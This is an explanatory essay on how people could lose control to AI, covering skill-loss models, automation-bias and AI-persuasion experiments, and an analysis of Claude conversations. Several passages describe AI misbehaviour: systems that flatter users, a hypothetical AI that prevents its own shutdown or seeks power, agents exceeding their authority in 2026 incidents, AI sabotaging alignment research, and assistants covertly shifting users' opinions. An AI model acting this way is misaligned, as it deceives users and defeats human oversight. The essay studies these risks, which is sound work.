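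Honest advice from AI systems would be another safeguard. If the systems are aligned, a president or a voter can ask one whether people are losing control and get a truthful answer. But an assistant that does what its user wants may also satisfy the user's wish to keep a cherished belief or avoid causing trouble. A participant in the LessWrong discussion calls this a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", because an AI that satisfies unwise preferences does not create wisdom from nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself describes a hypothetical world with about twenty leading AI companies in which most customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the risks. Truthful systems remain on sale, but a shrinking minority uses them.

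Even if AI gave everyone good advice, the balance of power might still shift. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies and states can coordinate better than individuals, so they may gain more from AI even if every citizen has a loyal AI representative. Such representatives would still help a little, but the paper proposes a political remedy, something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

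People can correct the goals of a corrigible AI system, but somebody has to order the correction. If the people with the authority to do so are profiting from the present course, even a perfectly corrigible system will continue on it. This weakens the claim, made in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that corrigible AI would solve gradual disempowerment because people could correct the system when they saw the harm.

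*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether people should keep deciding at all, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI might be a grave mistake. The AI may make better decisions, but the people who hand them over will later want to check that it is as well aligned as they thought, and to take the decisions back if it isn't. Their ability to do this depends on what they still know.

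### Forgetting how to take a decision back

People can gradually lose control through a series of sensible choices. They delegate a task because AI does it well. Their checks rarely find a mistake, so they check less. They get less practice at the task, and their employer stops training successors. When conditions change and the AI fails, the institution still has the right to intervene, but nobody there can judge the output or do the work.

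In the model of learning in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), people learn much less from a task when they do it with AI than when they do it alone. Their performance can stay acceptable as long as the tasks are familiar, so the loss of skill may go unnoticed until the tasks change.

#### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, explain how a community could lose knowledge even though each member acts sensibly. A good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to know how a disease works and what is wrong with this patient. When she studies the patient, she also learns a little about the disease, which helps other doctors later. Her own contribution is tiny, so she has no personal incentive to produce that shared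 benefit. If an AI agent tells her what is wrong with the patient, she studies less, and doctors as a group learn less about the disease.

In slightly simplified notation, shared knowledge changes from one period to the next like this:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (*X*ₜ + λ*Ie*ₜ)]

*X* is the precision of shared knowledge, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *e* is the effort each of them makes, and λ is how much shared knowledge a unit of effort produces. Σ² measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. People choose their effort so that

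*e*^(1/η) = *k* · *G*(*X*) · *g*(*Y*), where *Y* = *y*₀ + *me* + τ

*G*(*X*) is the chance of getting the general part right. *Y* is how precisely a person knows the case, which depends on what they knew at the start (*y*₀), their own effort and the accuracy of the AI's advice (τ). The constants *k* and *m* reflect how useful and productive effort is. *g*(*Y*) is the benefit of a little more precision, which shrinks as *Y* grows. More shared knowledge therefore encourages effort, and more accurate AI advice discourages it.

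The outcome depends on η, the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in the reward for learning. If η is above 4, knowledge can collapse completely, because when shared knowledge *X* is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people make is proportional to *X*^(η/2). With η = 6, halving shared knowledge reduces the effort needed to a quarter but the effort made to an eighth, so knowledge continues to shrink. With η = 2, the effort made only halves, and knowledge recovers.

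Above an elasticity of 4, the accuracy of the AI also has a tipping point. If accuracy is below that point, a community that starts with plenty of shared knowledge keeps much of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Above the tipping point, shared knowledge disappears however much the community starts with. A small improvement in the AI can therefore make the long-run level of shared knowledge drop suddenly. Below an elasticity of 4, shared knowledge doesn't collapse in this way, but better advice still reduces it. In both cases, welfare is highest when the AI's advice is less than perfectly accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who withholds the advice until knowledge has recovered and then permanently limits its accuracy.

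At an elasticity of 4, which is steep, a 10 per cent fall in the reward for learning makes people cut their effort by about 34 per cent. The paper suggests that effort is less elastic where institutions require a minimum, as medicine does with its years of compulsory training. Complete collapse is therefore most plausible where learning is voluntary, and a slower loss is possible elsewhere. Communities that share knowledge more widely can tolerate more accurate AI, though the tipping point rises only with the logarithm of their size.

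The paper doesn't estimate η for any profession or locate any real AI system relative to the tipping point. Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical, and it has not been peer reviewed. Its main version assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which fits poorly in mathematics, where software can check a machine's proofs. When they let AI make discoveries, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level. If AI makes people much better at pooling what they know, that could outweigh the harm. The model is about knowledge and welfare rather than power, but it bears on control because a council that has lost the general knowledge behind its decisions will struggle to understand a budget well enough to refuse it.

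#### A model of delegation and lost skill

Park and colleagues model the loss of skill itself. Here *H* is human capability and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate, both between 0 and 1:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

People learn at rate α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, and having some skill helps them gain more. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets people relearn from almost no skill. They forget at rate β as they delegate. In the second equation, delegation grows at a speed set by γ when the AI's capability *K* exceeds people's own, and social pressure δ adds to that growth.

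For any *K* below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes, full skill without delegation and no skill with complete delegation, and the starting point determines which one occurs. The skilled outcome stops being stable when *K* reaches 1, where the AI is as good as a fully skilled person. The paper's headline threshold of about 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people, in which random events make individuals dependent earlier than the equations alone would. Average human capability in the simulation stays above 0.80 as long as *K* is below 0.80, but is 0.59 when *K* is 0.85 and 0.16 when *K* is 0.90. Other settings put the threshold between 0.82 and 0.92.

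Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate from one figure in each of four fields. In medicine, for example, they start from a 21 per cent fall in the rate at which endoscopists found growths after 12 weeks of working with AI:

β = −ln(1 − 0.21) / 12 ≈ 0.02 per week

A curve with one adjustable number can always be made to pass through one figure, so these four fits do not test the model. A better test uses 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the OECD's international school test. The learning equation, with three adjustable numbers, accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in those scores. But the technology in that test is the internet between 2003 and 2022, and a slow decline in school results is not evidence of a sudden collapse at a threshold. The paper presents the threshold as a hypothesis.

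They also place real AI models on the scale by dividing each model's scores on four professional and academic tests by human experts' scores. GPT-4 averages 0.86 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averages 0.96. An AI that passes a bar exam may be a much poorer lawyer than its score suggests, so these results do not mean that society crossed the threshold in 2023.

The claim that lost skill is practically irreversible also needs qualifying. Park and colleagues put the time to relearn from nothing at around 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01. But by their first equation, people who stop delegating altogether would go from zero to half of full capability in about 4.6/α, because each skill they regain helps them learn the next. In the paper's simulations, too, reducing ε from 0.25 to 0.01 makes recovery only 2.8 times as long, whereas 1/(αε) implies 25 times. Recovery could still be slow, since the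 value of α that fits the school scores is 0.013. If this is a yearly rate and applies to other skills, reaching half of full capability would take some 350 years. In the model, though, the main obstacle is that people with little skill and a good AI have every reason to keep delegating.

Regular practice without AI would help. With *K* at 0.90, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI raises long-run capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and keeping it above one half requires doing two fifths. People who delegate one skill could spend the time on another, but in a version of the model with two skills, this works only until AI becomes good at both.

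Institutions can also notice that skills are fading and act to maintain them. The US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that airline pilots fly manually more often. But aviation has advantages that most offices lack, because pilots can practise in simulators and investigators examine every serious crash. If staff in a city finance office forget how to draft a budget, they have no simulator to practise in, and their failures may look like ordinary bad budgets.

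### An AI system that takes control

Control could also end because an AI system works against human oversight. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* gives four premises for the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100:

1. It is practically possible to build AI that could disempower humanity by then.
2. If it is possible, someone will build it, because the incentives are strong and coordination is difficult.
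3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, since alignment is a hard technical problem and many different actors may build powerful systems.
4. Disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so such AI will try to do it.

The last premise does not require a machine that hates people or enjoys power. Suppose a system's only goal is to reduce a city's energy bill. If someone switches the system off, it can't reduce the bill any further, so preventing the shutdown serves the goal better than allowing it. Money, computing power and influence over officials would also help, as they would with most other goals.

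But power can be useful for a goal and still not be worth seizing. A system that has to balance one year's budget would gain little by seizing the treasury, and it would risk being caught. The argument is much stronger for systems with open-ended goals and long time horizons than for those with narrow, short tasks. An AI could also become very powerful without people losing control, as a large company can grow while the state keeps the power to regulate it. And the argument depends on all four premises being true. Someone who gives each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together only a 41 per cent chance, though that would still be alarming.

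Developers could catch a dangerous system by testing it on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. The usual reply is that a system capable of planning might behave well during the tests and differently afterwards, and that developers racing each other have less time to find out. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents exceeded their authority, are stronger evidence that AI systems can be misaligned than that they seek power, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is not necessarily seeking power for any wider purpose.

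Misalignment also removes most of the safeguards against gradual disempowerment. If an AI is working against people, owners can't rely on it to manage their wealth and leaders can't rely on its warnings. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a middle level of alignment, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, may be unstable. Sufficiently aligned systems would help researchers improve alignment, while less aligned ones would hinder or sabotage the work. If so, a society might not stay for long at the middle level that arguments about gradual disempowerment assume.

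### Sudden loss and accumulating loss

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms build up. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises her accumulative scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society until they combine and it collapses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes a gradual loss of resilience that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. An accumulating loss can therefore end suddenly. For example, a city might depend on one AI supplier for ten years without trouble, then discover that it can't run its own services when the supplier goes bankrupt.

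Control could also be lost quickly or slowly, whichever of the three routes it takes. A power-seeking system could collect influence over many years, and an arms race could push people out of military decisions within months. But speed does affect how well people can respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss would give people time to understand the problem, so much of the work on it can wait. That is reasonable if the early signs are visible and the institutions that should act on them still work. It is less reassuring if performance looks normal while people lose the skills they would need to respond.

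Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In his reading, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, and their societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Real people interpret what is happening and act on it, sometimes before the danger arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail may cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects that the mere prospect of very advanced AI could provoke major conflict.

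The competition argument explains why people might give up control even if most of them would rather keep it, so the door metaphor alone does not answer it. Organised resistance could counter the competitive pressure if it led to rules that bind all the competitors. It could also make things worse, for example if a frightened government hurried to adopt AI before its rivals did. Jedlička makes a good case that more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, but he does not show that the additional ones are safer.

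The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to doubt a rapid loss of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because people, organisations and laws change slowly, even when the technology improves quickly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Similarly, a public agency that needs three years to replace its payroll software is unlikely to give an AI agent control of its budget within a year.

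Slow adoption gives legislators time to set rules and institutions time to keep their staff in practice, but competition still pushes in the same direction. People can also still lose their skills gradually. Park and colleagues' figure for airline pilots, for example, assumes about twenty years of flying with an autopilot. A system that seeks power would not have to wait for city halls to adopt it if it could act from inside the company that built it.

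## Experiments on people who supervise AI or take its advice

Whether an institution keeps control of its decisions depends partly on what its staff do when an AI system is wrong. Experimenters can observe this directly, because they know the right answers and choose which advice each participant sees. They can also measure how much an AI changes people's minds.

### How often people catch wrong advice

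The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would look credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

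| Radiologists | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions. After a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating about four times out of five, and even the very experienced ones did so more than half the time.

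*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not prompt them. People made both kinds of error with older automated systems in research on aviation and monitoring tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Errors of omission may be the greater worry with AI agents, because a supervisor who can't watch every step has to wait for the agent to ask for approval or raise an alarm.

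The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without advice. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That figure presumably refers to odds, because the probability could rise tenfold only if participants were right at most a tenth of the time without advice.

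Three wrong suggestions in ten is a high error rate, so the radiologists' results can't be applied directly to a hospital. A more reliable system would give radiologists fewer wrong suggestions, but also less reason to look for them.

### Rejecting advice that is right

Radiologists in the same experiment also made the opposite error to automation bias, departing from suggestions that were correct. Inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating 20.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. Copying all 40 suggestions would have produced the right rating in 70 per cent of cases, and only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point.

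A short formula shows when human review improves accuracy. Suppose that the AI is right with probability *p*, that the reviewer keeps a correct answer with probability *a*, and that the reviewer corrects a wrong one with probability *c*. The final answer is then right with probability

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*

This is higher than *p* only if *p* is below *c* / (*c* + 1 − *a*). For the very experienced radiologists, the limit is 0.455 / (0.455 + 0.177), or 72 per cent. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would be right 79 per cent of the time, and the hospital would get more accurate ratings from the AI alone.

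This evidence supports one premise of the competition argument, that a person makes the result worse in a growing number of decisions. But people would probably reject less advice from a system that had earned their trust. An employer may also want a reviewer for reasons other than average accuracy, such as having someone who can take over when the AI fails on a new kind of case.

Doctors sometimes gain little from a good AI adviser. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which doctors worked through written cases. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model performed well alone. The doctors may have distrusted the model or not known how to use it well, and other work suggests that training helps. A later trial with patient-care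 tasks found a modest improvement.

People may also trust advice because it agrees with them. The Transmitter reports on a March 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the affirming answers more and often called the models objective or fair. A supervisor with this habit would accept bad advice that matches her opinion and reject good advice that doesn't. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged the output of an AI they knew to be usually, but not always, correct, and concludes that it is difficult to give them useful help.

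### What makes people check

Incentives seem to have a large effect on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's online task marketplace for jobs in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it had experts doing tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI's advice. But the experts differed from the online workers in knowledge as well as motivation, so the comparison can't separate the two. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists were also experts working in their own field, and they still followed a lot of bad advice.

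People also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Short deadlines and heavy caseloads would presumably have a similar effect because they leave less time for each check, though time pressure is not the same as difficulty.

The same review reports that showing people the reasons for an AI's recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. This complicates the requirement that people understand a decision to control it. A councillor who reads a fluent justification for closing a library may feel she understands the decision, but the justification would have been just as fluent if the forecast behind it had been wrong.

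Another approach is to have people commit to a position before they see any advice. In *Borrowed or kept?*, one group could open a writing assistant only after submitting their own position and an outline of three to five points, which they then compared with the AI's outline. Another group could use the assistant directly. Both groups had the same model with the same instructions, so only the interface differed. The experiment concerns how people reason afterwards without AI, not whether they catch its errors. But a city council could similarly withhold its software's draft until members had recorded their own views, then measure how far the draft changed those views.

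Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that patients use before seeing a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors whose patients had used PreA from those of other doctors, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The doctors therefore don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the notes could also be similar because the doctors and the chatbot usually agreed, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

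### AI against expert persuaders

A conversational AI can argue for its answer, including with the people who are supposed to check it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, then rated their agreement again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

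| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
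| AI models | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues themselves. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

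The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

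At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a listener hears one every 23 seconds and would need about three hours to check them all at five minutes each. Participants could not judge accuracy unaided either, since their impression that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of false claims in the conversation (0.05). Training people to resist may therefore work less well than slowing the AI down. A committee could limit the length of AI-written submissions and allow a day between a submission and the vote, although none of these experiments tested such a rule in a real committee.

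In another experiment, AI also outperformed people at raising money. The 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Beforehand, some chatted with an AI, some with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and a third group chatted about an unrelated topic. Compared with the third group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

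When 2,782 participants in the policy experiments rated their agreement again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A follow-up on donations after about four and a half months found no detectable effect from either the AI or the human persuaders. A single conversation long before a vote would therefore change few minds by voting day, though one the night before might change many.

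Who gains power from AI persuasion depends on who has access to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rich campaigns and governments could use the best systems to replace the human persuaders they now pay. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models will argue for, which would be a form of agenda control. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with wealthier opponents, and people might become better informed if the claims were accurate.

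### The political trials of December 2025

Two large trials, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, help explain which AI systems persuade and whom. In the *Science* trial, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a static 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

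A campaign would not need the largest models either. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company's restrictions on its flagship model would not stop someone from doing this with a freely available one.

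The AI was often less accurate when it was more persuasive. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to argue by giving information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed, but would make false claims almost 30 per cent of the time. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. An honest AI might therefore be about as persuasive as a careless one, if it could find enough true claims to make.

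Lin and colleagues' *Nature* trial tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates in real elections. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The chatbots moved support by around 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of this effect remained a month later. The effect was largest among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. One of the researchers told Science in Poland that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than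 one percentage point.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots shifted ratings by ten points on average, according to Smithsonian magazine. Scientific American gives the samples as about 1,500 and 2,100 people. The chatbots also had double-digit effects in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by 2024 and probably much less about psychedelics policy. Most collective decisions concern obscure matters, such as a single budget line. If unfamiliarity explains the difference, AI could have more influence over these decisions than over a presidential election.

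Rival chatbots would partly cancel out each other's effects if voters talked to both. The effects might not cancel evenly, because chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries, even when told to be factual.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This result agrees with the *Science* trial on tailoring but not on dialogue. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of messages, and it was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased.

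### Writing assistants that change their users' minds

A writing assistant can influence people who don't think they are in an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

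Several of the same researchers followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes one in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions in favour of the tests as they typed, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they started. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had more effect than the list, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

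About 30 per cent of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too, so the AI may influence people even when they don't adopt its words. This evidence is weaker than the main result because these people chose to reject the suggestions and may have differed from the others to begin with.

In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier, and these again moved towards the assistant's side. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Neither warning some of them of the bias beforehand nor telling others immediately afterwards reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

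This seems to conflict with the finding that ChatGPT persuades less when people see it as biased, possibly because people can resist an argument they notice, but a suggestion in the middle of a sentence passes too quickly for them to do so. The failure of the warnings is a problem for rules that rely on awareness, such as the EU AI Act's provision on automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), this is the only psychological bias the Act names. The writing experiments tested opinions rather than oversight, but they are a reason to check whether awareness changes what overseers do.

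In the earlier example of residents who let one assistant draft their replies to a budget consultation, a slanted assistant could change their opinions as well as their replies, and most of them might not notice.

### AI as a mediator

In 2024, Tessler and colleagues published the best-known experiment with an AI mediator, a system meant to help a group find a position its members can share. The paper appeared in *Science*, and they called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write down their opinions on a question. The AI drafts possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward the winner of the simulated vote. The members criticise this statement, and the AI revises it.

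*Habermolt* (2026) reports that in a large UK study by Tessler and colleagues, participants rated the AI's statements above those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the groups were less divided after the process. Participants also preferred the statements that the AI had revised after their criticism, even when the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort. The researchers put less weight on beating human mediators than on the chance to make deliberation quicker, fairer and possible for many more people.

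These are real benefits for collective control. Most people never take part in a moderated discussion of public policy, partly because good moderators are scarce. Members can also criticise the draft, which gives them more power than the councillors in the earlier library hours example, who could only accept or reject the AI's proposal.

The experiment does not show that the groups made better decisions. People can approve of a statement because it is wise, well written, or too vague to offend anyone. Division could likewise fall because people understood each other better or because they read a persuasive text. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to use questions with known answers or check later how the decisions turned out.

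Fairness also depends on how much weight the AI gives minority opinions, which the members did not choose. In its first statements, the AI weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After the criticism, it tended to give minorities more than their share. Suppose three members of a group of nine oppose a plan. Extra weight might protect them from a majority that would otherwise ignore them, or it might weaken a plan that two thirds of the group want. A group can reasonably choose either rule, and many constitutions give minorities special protection. But the members should know which rule applies and be able to change it.

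Other systems give the AI a different role. Pol.is, which *Habermolt* also describes, collects votes and groups people by how they voted, so participants can see where they disagree without anyone writing a consensus statement. Fish and colleagues developed a theory for choosing a short list of statements that represents opinions proportionally. Roughly, if 100 residents submit opinions and the city will publish five statements, any 20 residents who agree should find their view in one of them. Such a guarantee would limit agenda control, because an AI choosing the statements could not leave out a large minority.

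Summaries can shift opinion even when no option is missing. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results about disputed issues. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw an AI summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its position. Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. An official who reads an AI summary of public comments before the comments themselves is in a similar position. Officials could, however, give two colleagues different summaries, or none, and compare their conclusions.

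Participants' limited attention constrains all of these methods. *Habermolt* points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It instead delegates deliberation to AI representatives. This would let many more people take part in name, but they would miss the discussion itself. In Tessler and colleagues' study, the people who became less divided had taken part in the discussion. Citizens may see no reason to accept a compromise that their AI representatives agreed to.

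### From one reader to an institution

In most of these experiments, people face the AI alone, briefly and with little to lose. A radiologist who misses a tumour in a study harms nobody, and the donors were spending a £1 bonus. Real stakes might make people more careful, but real workplaces are also busier. The radiology study also relied on ten correct suggestions to earn the radiologists' trust, whereas a system in daily use may be right thousands of times before its first serious mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the persuasive effects that faded after a single conversation.

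Institutions can also correct a member's error, and their rules determine how well they do it. Suppose that five very experienced radiologists rate each image separately, and that each has a 45.5 per cent chance of getting it right after a wrong suggestion. If the hospital goes with the majority, it will catch the error about 42 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one radiologist alone. If a single dissent is enough to trigger a second examination, the chance that at least one of them catches the error is

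1 − 0.545⁵ ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the five radiologists make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic when all of them have seen the same suggestion. The hospital could make their judgements more independent by hiding the suggestion from one or two of them. It would also have to handle false alarms. Each radiologist departs from a correct suggestion 17.7 per cent of the time, so at least one of the five would object to about 62 per cent of the correct suggestions. A hospital that had to re-examine most of its images would soon be tempted to require more objections, and requiring three would return it to majority rule.

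## What records of everyday use show about handing over decisions

Companies that run AI systems can see what people use them for outside experiments, and in numbers no laboratory could recruit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports a software analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were from Anthropic, and the other two had co-written Kulveit's paper on gradual disempowerment.

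### Personal decisions in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland (reality distortion). It might pressure her into valuing the economy above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife (value judgement distortion). Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position (action distortion). Following advice does not count as disempowerment if the advice is accurate and fits the person's own values.

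Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm, from none to severe. For action distortion, a mild case is someone who asks "should I send this now?" but stays in charge, and a severe case is someone who outsources many decisions in several areas of life. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. On a test set, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard for a four-level scale, since rating a "severe" case as "moderate" counts as close enough.

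Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 involving severe reality distortion. The other two kinds each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

Milder delegation was more common. The researchers examined 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, just under one per cent of the sample. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The share was about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and under 1 per cent for software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all use.

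Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and apparently sent its drafts word for word. A few came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs of someone having adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

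Most of these people had asked for the advice, and although all of them could have refused it, they rarely argued with it. A single transcript can't show whether someone talked to a friend afterwards and changed their mind.

#### Changes over time and users' ratings

Anthropic deletes most conversations after a limited period, so the researchers used a different sample to study changes over time. It contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. People were discussing risky topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics.

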